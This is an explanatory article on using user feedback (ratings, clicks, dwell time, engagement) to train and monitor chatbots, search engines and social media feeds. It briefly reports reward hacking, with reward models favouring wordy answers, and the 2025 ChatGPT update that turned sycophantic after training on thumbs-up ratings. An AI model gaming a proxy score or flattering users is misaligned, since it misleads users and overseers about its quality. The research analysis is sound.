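# Overseeing AI with feedback from many users: explicit ratings and engagement signals

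## What user feedback is and how it is used to oversee AI

User feedback is what a company can learn about its product from the people who use it. It may be a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, a survey reply, a click on a search result, or a question that someone rephrases and asks again. A chatbot with millions of users writes far more text than any staff could read, so its maker combines this feedback into counts, averages or scores. The maker uses these to oversee the chatbot by finding out how it behaves in practice and correcting it.

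### Explicit and implicit feedback

User feedback is usually divided into explicit and implicit, a distinction that comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018) reviews 19 papers on systems that learn from the people operating them, and it separates the two kinds by whether users are aware of giving feedback. Users give explicit feedback by entering an assessment through an interface made for the purpose, knowing that the system will treat it as an assessment. The system infers implicit feedback from what users do while pursuing their own tasks, and they may not know that it is doing so. One photo-editing tool in the review learned from both explicit feedback, given through a slider, and implicit feedback, taken from the user's editing history.

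Votes, star ratings, thumbs up or down and survey answers are explicit feedback, while clicking, staying on a page, copying an answer and rephrasing a question are implicit feedback. Companies often summarize usage as an engagement metric, such as messages sent per day, or as retention, the share of users still active after a set time.

Whether feedback is explicit or implicit is separate from who gives it. A company pays annotators to judge outputs under written guidelines, while users judge in passing, by whatever standard they like. Annotators nearly always give explicit feedback, but they can give implicit feedback too. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to question chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. The workers rated the answers while a website recorded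 their mouse movements and, through their webcams, where they looked. They had agreed to the recording, but they moved the mouse in order to read, so the recorded behavior is implicit feedback even though the workers were paid.

Writers often treat the two distinctions as one, which causes the most confusion over heart reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, calls the hearts that people put on chatbot messages "implicit", apparently because they come from users during a chat and not from annotators at work. A later Meta paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), lists emoji reactions separately from "explicit feedback", which it uses to mean written comments. By the awareness test, a heart is explicit, because the user holds a finger on a message, picks a symbol of approval and means it as a judgement. A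 published result about "implicit feedback" may therefore concern deliberate votes.

### Training, release and monitoring

Companies use pooled feedback to oversee AI at three stages. During training, they use it to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer or whether they would act on it. The reward model's score then serves as a goal in training the product. Before a release, companies can run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares what they do. Nie and colleagues typically send 10% of traffic to each version and compare the results over a week. After a release, staff watch for sudden changes in ratings or usage.

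OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company used feedback to train, test and monitor an update to ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model with several reward signals at once, and the April 2025 update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. After the rollout, it monitored early usage and user feedback for two days, then withdrew the update.

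These uses require different things from the data. A monitor can work with badly biased ratings, as long as they change when something goes wrong. A release test has to rank two versions correctly. Training requires the most, because the reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, including strange ones that appear only during training.

### The training loop

The loop starts when engineers collect logged conversations, remove private and unsafe material, and draw a sample. Their choices affect what the sample contains. For example, Nie and colleagues, whose product lets users talk to invented characters, limit each character to 3% of the sample, however popular it is.

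Next they fit a reward model. Where the data are choices between two answers, the usual method penalises the reward model for each pair by

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the answer that the judge preferred, y₂ the other answer and r the reward model's score. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets out this formula, which is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a way of turning pairwise choices into strength scores. If the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other, the penalty is about 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the penalty is about 2.13. Fitting adjusts the reward model to minimise the total penalty over the dataset. Where the data are single reactions, such as a thumbs-up, engineers instead fit a classifier that estimates the probability that a user will react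 that way.

The company then trains the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot from changing too much from its starting version. The company deploys the result, and users' reactions to it become data for the next round.

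The loop has to repeat because reward models quickly become outdated. Nie and colleagues trained one on annotators' choices up to September 2024. It picked the preferred answer in 72.5% of pairs from stored conversations in its latest batch, but in only 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three batches, which ran up to December. Guessing would give 50%. The team bases most of the reward on annotators' preferences and a smaller part on users' behaviour, because the behavioural data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

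### How the two kinds compare

Explicit feedback from users is scarce. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and at Meta hearts appeared on roughly 0.1% of chatbot messages. Chang and colleagues also point to earlier work in which frequent requests for feedback lowered satisfaction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses chat logs because direct requests can disrupt a conversation. A company can pay annotators, but its budget limits how many people judge each answer. Implicit feedback accumulates with every session and needs no labelling.

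Implicit feedback is hard to interpret. For example, in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) model whether a user copies an answer as Y = Y* × T. Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer and T is 1 if the user was disposed to act on it, so a copy (Y = 1) requires both. When no copy occurs, the user may have disliked the answer, or liked it and simply read it, so the log contains no clear negative feedback. The disposition to act also varies with the conversation. People copy facts into their notes, but they seldom copy small talk, however much they enjoyed it. Clicks are also subject to position bias, since people tend to click whatever comes first.

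Behaviour can still reveal preferences that the text of an answer does not. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, reward models given only the question and the two answers predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time. Adding mouse and gaze features raised accuracy to 64%. Mouse data helped most with long answers, where people had to scroll, and gaze data helped most with short ones. The gain is real, but it comes from a small sample of 695 paired comparisons, and 27 workers completed 80% of all the tasks in the study.

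An explicit rating at least shows whether someone approves, but a yes or no doesn't show how strongly they feel. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, imagine two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each win 60% approval. On a finer scale, the abortion answers might cluster at the extremes and the traffic answers near the middle. They asked 39 people in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, and tried to predict the answers of one half of the group from those of the other. When they reduced the answers to a five-point scale, a trained pooling method matched plain averaging (with a correction for small samples) using about 44% fewer people. With yes-or-no answers, the advantage almost disappeared. More sophisticated pooling therefore adds little to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings,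 because they don't record how strongly people feel.

Each source also leaves people out. Explicit ratings omit the majority of users, who don't give any. They also miss parts of a conversation. Nie and colleagues noticed that users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and react only to the final answer. Implicit feedback includes the silent users, but only while they keep using the product. Annotators label every item they are given, but they are not the product's users and they have their own habits. Min and colleagues searched a public dataset of annotators' choices, released by the AI company Anthropic, for signs that people favoured long or flattering answers. Human reviewers checked 100 of the flagged labels and judged 47 of them wrong. Because the search selected suspicious cases, this is not the error rate of the whole dataset, but it shows that paid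 judgements need checking too.

### Why more data does not cure bias

Selection bias arises when the people or moments that produce feedback differ from those that do not. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers 10,000 users once each and satisfies 80% of them. Satisfied users rate the answer 1% of the time, while dissatisfied users, who have more reason to respond, do so 4% of the time. The log then contains 80 thumbs-up (1% of 8,000) and 80 thumbs-down (4% of 2,000), so 50% of the ratings are positive even though 80% of users were satisfied.

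In general, if s is the share of satisfied users, and p and q are the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users vote, the score tends towards

sp / (sp + (1 − s)q).

The number of answers does not appear in this formula. With 160 votes, the usual 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. With a million answers and 16,000 votes, it shrinks to 0.8 points, which makes the company more confident in the same wrong figure of 50%.

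A biased score can still show which of two versions is better as long as p and q stay fixed, because it then rises whenever s does. But an update can change the voting rates. Suppose a new version has a warmer tone, which leads satisfied users to vote 2% of the time, while the share of satisfying answers falls to 75%. Out of 10,000 answers there are now 150 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, so the score rises from 50% to 60% even though the product has got worse. An A/B test that counted only thumbs would not catch this. Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but the users who choose to vote can still differ between them.

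Nobody can detect the error from the votes alone, because a chatbot that satisfied half its users would also collect 80 positive and 80 negative votes if all of them voted 1.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues address the related problem with copied answers by estimating, for each answer, the chance that the user liked it and the chance that the user would act. They prove that their training objective is unbiased if these estimates match the true probabilities, but nobody can check that directly in a real log, and their experiments used feedback simulated from existing ratings. A simpler remedy is to survey users about 400 randomly chosen answers, which would put satisfaction at 80%, give or take 4 points, if nearly everyone replied.

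### Proxies and the limits of what users can see

Even an unbiased rating is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants, such as answers that are correct and serve the user well. Goodhart's law holds that a proxy tends to lose its connection with the goal once people use it to guide their decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy, but the idea is now also used in machine learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups it with reward hacking, which means raising the measured score through behaviour that does not achieve what the score was meant to represent.

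Suppose careful answers tend to be long, so long answers get more approval. Length is then a fair guide to quality in the old logs. Once a chatbot trains against a reward model fitted to those logs, it can raise its score by writing more without taking any more care, and length stops being a reliable guide. Nie and colleagues found a similar problem in reward models fitted to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because users seldom rated clarifying questions, the models scored wordy answers higher.

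This is also a reason to keep the feedback used in training separate from the feedback used to test releases. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings supply the reward and also decide the release test, an update that has learned to collect thumbs-ups will pass whether or not it is better. In OpenAI's account, these ratings appear in both roles. A signal that was not used in training is a more independent check, though it may miss the same problems.

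One of those blind spots would remain even if every user voted honestly, because people can judge only what they can see. Somebody who asks for a summary of a long report usually hasn't read the report. Min and colleagues cite earlier research in which people struggled to evaluate summaries of long passages because they could not review the whole source. Such a reader can judge whether the summary was clear, but not whether it left out an important paragraph. Users also can't judge advice whose results appear months later, or harm to somebody outside the conversation.

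Scalable oversight is the wider problem of how people can supervise work that is too long or difficult for them to check unaided. Some researchers give the judge an AI assistant. Min and colleagues instead compare non-experts' labels with a small set from experts, so that the non-experts can adjust how they judge. Both approaches suit annotators, who have time and instructions, better than users who quickly press a rating button before asking their next question.

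## Web search: learning from clicks and browsing

A search engine has to decide which matching pages to list first. Researchers originally trained most rankings on relevance judgements, in which a person looks at a query and a result and records how well they match. Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, describe this work as too slow and tedious to supply large amounts of data. A commercial engine may need millions of labels, and a new set for every language it serves.

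Clicks are easy to collect because a search engine's servers can log them as people search. By 1996 researchers had an algorithm that adjusted a ranking to move clicked links upwards. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) identifies Direct Hit as the first commercial search engine to use clicks, although Direct Hit's exact method was unpublished. The paper also cites work from 2006 in which clicks, combined with signals such as reading time, made a real search engine's results more accurate. Researchers still needed labels from hired judges to find out how informative a click was.

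### What people look at before they click

A log records what someone clicked but not what they looked at before clicking. For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of Cornell University students as they used Google. In the first phase, 34 students answered ten questions, and the eye tracker produced usable data for 29 of them. Half the questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and half asked for a fact, such as where New York's tallest mountain is.

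The second phase had 22 students, 16 of them with usable eye-tracking data. A server between the students and Google altered some of the results pages. One group saw Google's order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole list in reverse order. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything.

Five judges separately ranked the results by how promising their snippets looked. A snippet is the title, extract and address that the engine displays for each page. In the first phase, the judges saw the snippets in shuffled order so that Google's ranking could not sway them. When two judges each had a preference between the same two snippets, they agreed 89.5% of the time.

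The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but they clicked the first far more. This might only mean that Google usually puts the better result first. The second phase tested that explanation by counting the results pages on which students clicked just one of the top two:

| Order shown | Snippet the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
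|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's own | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The better result won 34 times out of 36 when it came first, but 9 times out of 24 when it came second. The counts are small, but the difference is statistically significant in both conditions. Joachims and colleagues call this effect of position trust bias, because they suspect that the students relied on Google to put the best result at the top.

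The students also responded to quality. When the list was reversed, the average rank of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. If they had kept choosing the same results regardless of position, the average on a page of ten would have moved to about 8.3, since the result at rank k moves to rank 11 − k. They also clicked less often on the reversed list, and judges rated the results they clicked as worse. People settle for a mediocre result when the alternatives are poor, so a click depends on the other results as well as on position, and can't serve as an absolute grade.

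### Treating a click as a comparison

The eye-tracking data suggested another way to use clicks. Students mostly read the results from the top down. Before they clicked the third result, they had looked at the second in 82.6% of cases and at the first in 73.9%, but at the fourth in only 47.8%. So when someone clicks a result, they have usually seen and passed over the unclicked results above it.

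If someone clicks results 1, 3 and 5, Joachims and colleagues infer that result 3 is better than result 2, and that result 5 is better than results 2 and 4. They infer nothing about result 1, because the user skipped nothing to reach it. In the first phase, these inferences matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for a second judge. Accuracy in the second phase was 88.0% with Google's order, 79.6% with the top two results swapped and 83.0% with the list reversed, and these differences were not statistically significant. This is good evidence for the method, because a rule that merely tracked position would have failed on the reversed list.

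Another rule they tried did have this weakness. It assumes that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it, and it was 84.1% accurate in the first phase. But it would score 62.4% even if people always clicked the top result without looking, because Google's order is usually right. On the reversed list, its accuracy fell to 70.0%. A signal that tends to confirm the existing ranking can look accurate but do little to improve that ranking.

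The students were young, well educated and used to search engines, and Joachims and colleagues warn that less practised users might behave differently. The comparisons also disagreed with the judges about one time in five, which seems a high error rate for training data. To see how much error was tolerable, Radlinski and Joachims simulated 4,000 users, trained a ranking on their clicks, and then collected new clicks on the improved ranking. They did this at four levels of noise, at which between 5% and 48% of the inferred comparisons were wrong. The ranking improved at every level, though by less as the noise increased. But the simulated users' mistakes were random, so they tended to cancel out.

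### Correcting for position

Comparisons leave many clicks unused, including every click on the top result when the user clicks nothing else. Inverse propensity weighting uses all the clicks and gives more weight to those on results that users were unlikely to see. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) applied it to search rankings.

It starts from a simple model of a click, which *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) sets out. The user looks at the result at a given rank with probability p, called the propensity. Having looked, the user clicks if the result seems relevant, which happens with probability r. The chance of a click is therefore

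P(click) = p × r.

Position bias is the fall in p from the top of the page to the bottom. The engine wants to know r, so it divides the click rate by p:

r = P(click) / p.

For example, suppose the engine shows two results 1,000 times each. Result A is at rank 1, where everybody sees it, and gets 200 clicks. Result B is at rank 4, where 25% of users see it, and gets 80 clicks. The raw click rates are 0.20 and 0.08, so A looks better. The correction divides each rate by the share of users who see the result, so A scores 0.20 / 1 = 0.20 and B scores 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32. About 250 people saw B and 80 of them clicked it, so B should move above A.

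Dividing the rate by p is the same as counting each click 1/p times. Each click on B counts as four, which makes up for the three people in four who never saw it. Weighting clicks is useful because many queries are too rare to have a meaningful click rate. In the first phase of the eye-tracking study, 70% of the queries occurred only once. A training algorithm can still weight each click, and the errors average out over many queries. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) describes the theoretical result that a ranking trained on weighted clicks approaches the one that true relevance labels would produce.

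The correction makes the data noisier. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.025 for A but about ±0.07 for B, because the division also multiplies the random error in B's click rate by four. If nobody ever sees a result, p is zero and no weight can help, since there are no clicks to multiply.

Wang and colleagues' model of copied chatbot answers has the same structure, but it replaces the chance of looking with the user's disposition to act.

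### Estimating the chance that users look

The result depends on p, which the engine has to estimate. The most direct way is to show the same page at rank 1 to some users and at rank 4 to others, chosen at random. Its relevance is the same in both places, so r cancels out, and the ratio of the two click rates equals the ratio of the two propensities. If 32% of users click B at rank 1 and 8% click it at rank 4, then users are a quarter as likely to look at rank 4 as at rank 1. The drawback is that some users get a worse ranking.

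It takes less work to assume a formula, commonly p = (1/rank)^η, where η is the severity of position bias. With η = 1, the propensity at rank 4 is 0.25, as in the example. With η = 0.5, the propensity is 0.5, B's score drops to 0.16, and A stays on top. With η = 2, the propensity is 0.0625 and B's score rises to 1.28, which is impossible for a probability. A correction that is too small is especially hard to notice, because A stays on top and keeps collecting clicks that seem to justify its place.

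Engineers can also fit the propensities and the ranking together from ordinary logs, without an experiment. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* reports that inverse propensity weighting tolerates some error in the model of clicking. Estimation can still fail on real logs. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) reports the surprising result that propensities fitted to data from a real search engine did not decrease with rank. The paper suggests that page layout, invalid clicks and malicious clicks may have distorted the estimates.

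They fell back on fixed weights based on the click rate at each rank, from 1 at the top to 2.51 at rank 10. In the example above, the rank 4 weight of 1.58 would turn B's 80 clicks into about 126, leaving A ahead with 200. These weights are stable, but they combine two effects. Results near the top get more clicks partly because more people see them and partly because they are better, and only the first effect needs correcting.

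A correction based only on how often people look at each result would not remove trust bias. The students looked at the first two results about equally often, so the correction would give both nearly the same weight and leave in the extra clicks that the first result gained from its position. An experiment that moves results around can capture some of this effect because it compares clicks rather than glances.

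### Dwell time, abandonment and repeated queries

Search engines also record what users do after they click a result, or when they don't click. Dwell time is how long a user stays on a page. A long stay may mean the page was useful or the answer was hard to find. Joachims and colleagues cite studies in which people spent longer on news stories that interested them, but also a search study in which reading time did not indicate relevance because it varied so much between people and tasks. Other researchers had more success when they combined reading time with other signals, such as how the user left the results page.

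A reformulated query is often easier to interpret. Someone who searches for "oed", clicks nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result has probably shown what the first search should have returned. Joachims and colleagues tested this by assuming that the result clicked later was better than the top two results of the earlier search. Judges who read the pages agreed with this assumption 84.5% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (86.4%). The comparison also reveals good pages that the first search may have ranked too low for anybody to find. However, the researchers knew which queries belonged to the same question, and a search engine has to guess.

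Abandonment, when a user leaves without clicking anything, is the most ambiguous signal. If the results page is just a list of links, abandonment often means the search failed. But if the page shows the answer itself, such as a temperature or a date, the user may read it and leave satisfied. An engine that counted every abandonment as a failure would penalise pages that answer the query directly.

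### Votes and behaviour in web question answering

In *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering*, Shou, Bo and colleagues (2020) studied this situation in a commercial search engine. For some questions, the engine shows a passage extracted from a web page above the ordinary results, with a link to the source and a way to vote on whether the passage helped. The team, mostly Microsoft employees, wanted to know whether votes or user behaviour could be used to train the system that picks the passages.

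Votes were far too rare. Users cast fewer than ten votes per million passage displays, and there were about 17 negative votes for every positive one. At those rates, collecting 5,000 positive votes would take at least 9 billion displays.

The votes were also a misleading measure of quality. About 6% of them were positive, while paid judges rated 57.6% of the passages in one of the team's training sets relevant. The two samples may differ, and a relevant passage doesn't always satisfy the user. But if they were comparable, dissatisfied users would have been about 23 times as likely to vote as satisfied ones.

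The team took 18,000 pairs of questions and passages from the engine's logs for the first half of 2019. Users had seen each pair around 50 times, so the researchers could average behaviour over many people. Three crowd workers judged whether each passage was relevant, and their majority verdict became the label. The team then tried to predict these labels from what users had done.

Clicks on the passage's source were a poor guide to its relevance. More than two thirds of the relevant passages received no such clicks. Shou and colleagues give the example of a passage about children's normal body temperature. People who asked about children got their answer from the passage and had no need to click, while people who asked about adults clicked through to look for the right figure.

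The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random relevant passage above a random irrelevant one. Guessing gives 50%. Source clicks alone reached 58.3%, and counting only clicks followed by at least 5, 15 or 25 seconds on the page did not help. A model that combined 14 measures of behaviour reached 73.7%. The two most useful measures were the time users spent on the results page and how often they clicked only on results outside the answer.

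Several combinations of behaviour helped explain the missing clicks. If users stayed on the results page for a while and left without clicking, the passage was usually good. If they ignored its source and clicked other results, it was usually poor. If they clicked only a suggested related search, the passage had probably not addressed what they were asking. How often users rephrased their query mattered relatively little here, unlike in the eye-tracking study, where the researchers also knew which result the user eventually chose.

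Shou and colleagues used the combined model to label 4 million pairs automatically. They trained BERT, a language model, on these labels first and then on a smaller set from human judges. Training on the automatic labels first raised BERT's AUC by about 6 to 7 points. With the behaviour-based labels and 5,000 human labels, BERT scored 76.5%, slightly better than the 75.3% it scored with 30,000 human labels alone. Automatic labels based only on source clicks raised AUC by less, about 2 to 4 points.

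The benefit levelled off at around 4 million automatic labels, and it was less than one point on a public set of easier questions, where BERT already did well. The behavioural model carried over from English to French and German without adjustment, adding about 3 points in most tests. The method still relied on human judges, because the behavioural model had learned from 14,000 of their labels. The engine could then use that model to label millions of passages that nobody had judged.

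Search pages now also show AI-written answers, and the same ambiguity is likely to affect them. A user may skip the sources because the answer was complete, or click one to check a claim that looked wrong. Users may also be satisfied with a false answer, and the time they spend on the page would then count in its favour.

### Misleading titles

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for whether people saw a result, but not for whether they had a good reason to click it. Suppose result C is also at rank 4, and its title promises a free tax calculator that the page does not contain. If it gets 100 clicks in 1,000 showings, the correction gives it 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40, which puts it above both A and B. The arithmetic is right, because 40% of the people who saw C did want to open it. But their clicks measure the appeal of the snippet, and the correction scales them up like any others.

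The eye-tracking study offers weak evidence of this gap. In the second phase, comparisons inferred from clicks agreed with judgments of the snippets 83.1% of the time and with judgments of the pages 78.2% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant on its own, but most of the other rules showed a similar drop. The students in the study were looking for simple facts and homepages. The gap could be wider for searches where site owners compete for visitors and write their titles to attract them.

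More users would not solve the problem, because a misleading title biases everyone's clicks in the same direction, but what users do after clicking may help. Joachims and colleagues suggest that someone fooled by a snippet will return to the results and choose another link, so a search engine could discount clicks that end in a quick return. This works when the page obviously lacks what the user wanted, as with the missing calculator. However, a reader who believes a well-written but false page has no reason to go back, and a long visit will make that page look even better.

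## Social media feeds: engagement against stated preference

People don't type a query when they open a social media feed, so the platform has to guess what they want to see, mainly from what they did on earlier visits. This makes the feed a large test of whether people value what they spend time on.

### How platforms rank a feed

When someone opens the app, the platform gathers candidate posts, and its models predict how likely this person is to take various actions on each one. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of action, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The platform multiplies each predicted probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

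score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Each post's score is a sum, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) summarise a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. They describe this sum as the typical core of a feed's ranking formula, which often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

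The probabilities come from data, but people have to choose the weights, because a log of how often users comment doesn't show how many likes a comment is worth. Platforms often want the weights that keep the most users in the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to find them. Experiments can test only a few of the possible combinations of weights, and ordinary logs mix the effects of the feed with differences between its users.

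The formula also blurs the distinction between explicit and implicit feedback by treating both as actions to predict, even though a like is a deliberate judgement and a pause is not.

### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018, Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that Facebook would favour posts that started conversations and "meaningful interactions between people". He was then head of the company's News Feed. An internal note, which CNN later reported on, set out how many points each interaction earned in the first half of that year:

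| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment needed at least five different tokens (roughly words) to count as significant. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

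Suppose a feed used these points as its ranking weights. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of getting a like from the user, a 2% chance of a heart and a 0.5% chance of a significant comment. If we ignore closeness, the photo scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.005 × 30 = 0.45. A friend's furious post about an election has a 5% chance of a like, a 6% chance of an angry reaction and a 2% chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.06 × 5 + 0.02 × 30 = 0.95. The user is a quarter as likely to like the election post, but the feed ranks it well above the photo.

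The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a 2021 report based on internal documents, says Facebook began counting each reaction as five likes in 2017. Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Reactions Now More Important Than Likes* quotes the company as saying publicly that reactions would count "a little more than Likes". According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook's internal reasoning was that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed a stronger emotional response. But an angry face takes as much effort as a heart, and the points system counted every reaction as approval, which discarded what users had told Facebook about how they felt.

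Nieman Lab also describes a 2019 report that found the new ranking had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal analysis from 2020 in which the posts with the widest reach drew more "bad for the world" answers than average.

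Roughly four years after introducing reactions, Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and made love and sad worth two likes each. Inverse attributes the change to a large amount of evidence that users "didn't like" seeing angry reactions. In the example, the new weights lower the election post's score from 0.95 to 0.65 and the photo's from 0.45 to 0.39. The election post still ranks higher because most of its score came from comments. In 2021, Cunningham and colleagues report, Facebook also stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts. That would reduce the election post's score to 0.05.

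### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

YouTube concluded in 2011 that a click on a video didn't mean that the person had watched it, and in 2012 it added watch time to its recommendation system. Search engines can use dwell time in the same way to counter misleading titles. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks on YouTube fell at first but that more users stayed with it in the long run.

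Watch time includes time that viewers regret spending. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since most viewing isn't rated, YouTube trained a model on the survey answers to predict ratings for everyone. The resulting measure combines stated preference and behaviour. It still adds up minutes, so an hour of four-star video counts for far more than a minute of five-star video.

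At YouTube and Facebook, changes in content quality had opposite effects on engagement in the short and long term. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some of the ranking penalties on low-quality posts for a random group of users. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues, who report both cases, say launch experiments usually last one to two weeks, so a typical test would probably have favoured the worse feed in both cases.

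### Whether Twitter users wanted what they engaged with

Politics may partly explain what spread on Facebook after 2018. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two feeds for the same people at the same moment. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

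The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with the most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
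| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness that readers felt | +0.12 SD |
| Readers' view of their political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Readers wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Readers wanted to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 SD |

Overall, people wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more than the latest tweets. For political tweets they preferred the latest ones, even though the algorithm had personalized its choices. Yet the algorithm greatly increased use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

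The researchers also built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and it made participants happier. But these differences came almost entirely from showing participants fewer tweets from their political opponents and less hostility towards their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

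Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had been breaking ties at random. When they instead ranked tweets hostile to political opponents below others with the same score, hostility in the feed fell sharply and the feed no longer tilted further towards the reader's own side.

The stated-preference feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. With a larger pool, people might have chosen more civil tweets from their opponents. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit also captured only one moment, so it can't show how either kind of ranking changes people over time.

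### Two selves in one user

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) suggest how people can keep using something they don't value. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely guess that the guest wanted more.

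Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self may keep scrolling before the reflective self can decide. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

In a simplified version, someone is already scrolling one of two feeds. On feed A, they continue with probability 0.9 after each item, and each item has a net value of −0.1 to them after counting the time it takes. On feed B, they continue with probability 0.5, and each item has a net value of +1. The expected number of items is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 on A and 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 on B, so a platform that measures use would choose A. But the expected value to the user is 10 × (−0.1) = −1 on A and 2 × 1 = +2 on B.

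In the full model, the reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if it expects a loss. A feed like A would therefore lose its users once they knew what it was like. The model has four quantities:

- v, the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested
- W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing
- q, the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more
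- p, the chance after each item that the impulsive self carries on regardless

If the user opens the app, the expected length of a visit and its expected value are

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The last term in each line covers the items that the user sees after the reflective self has had enough. They lengthen the visit, but they cost time and give nothing back. With v = 2 and W = 1, three feeds compare as follows:

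| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |

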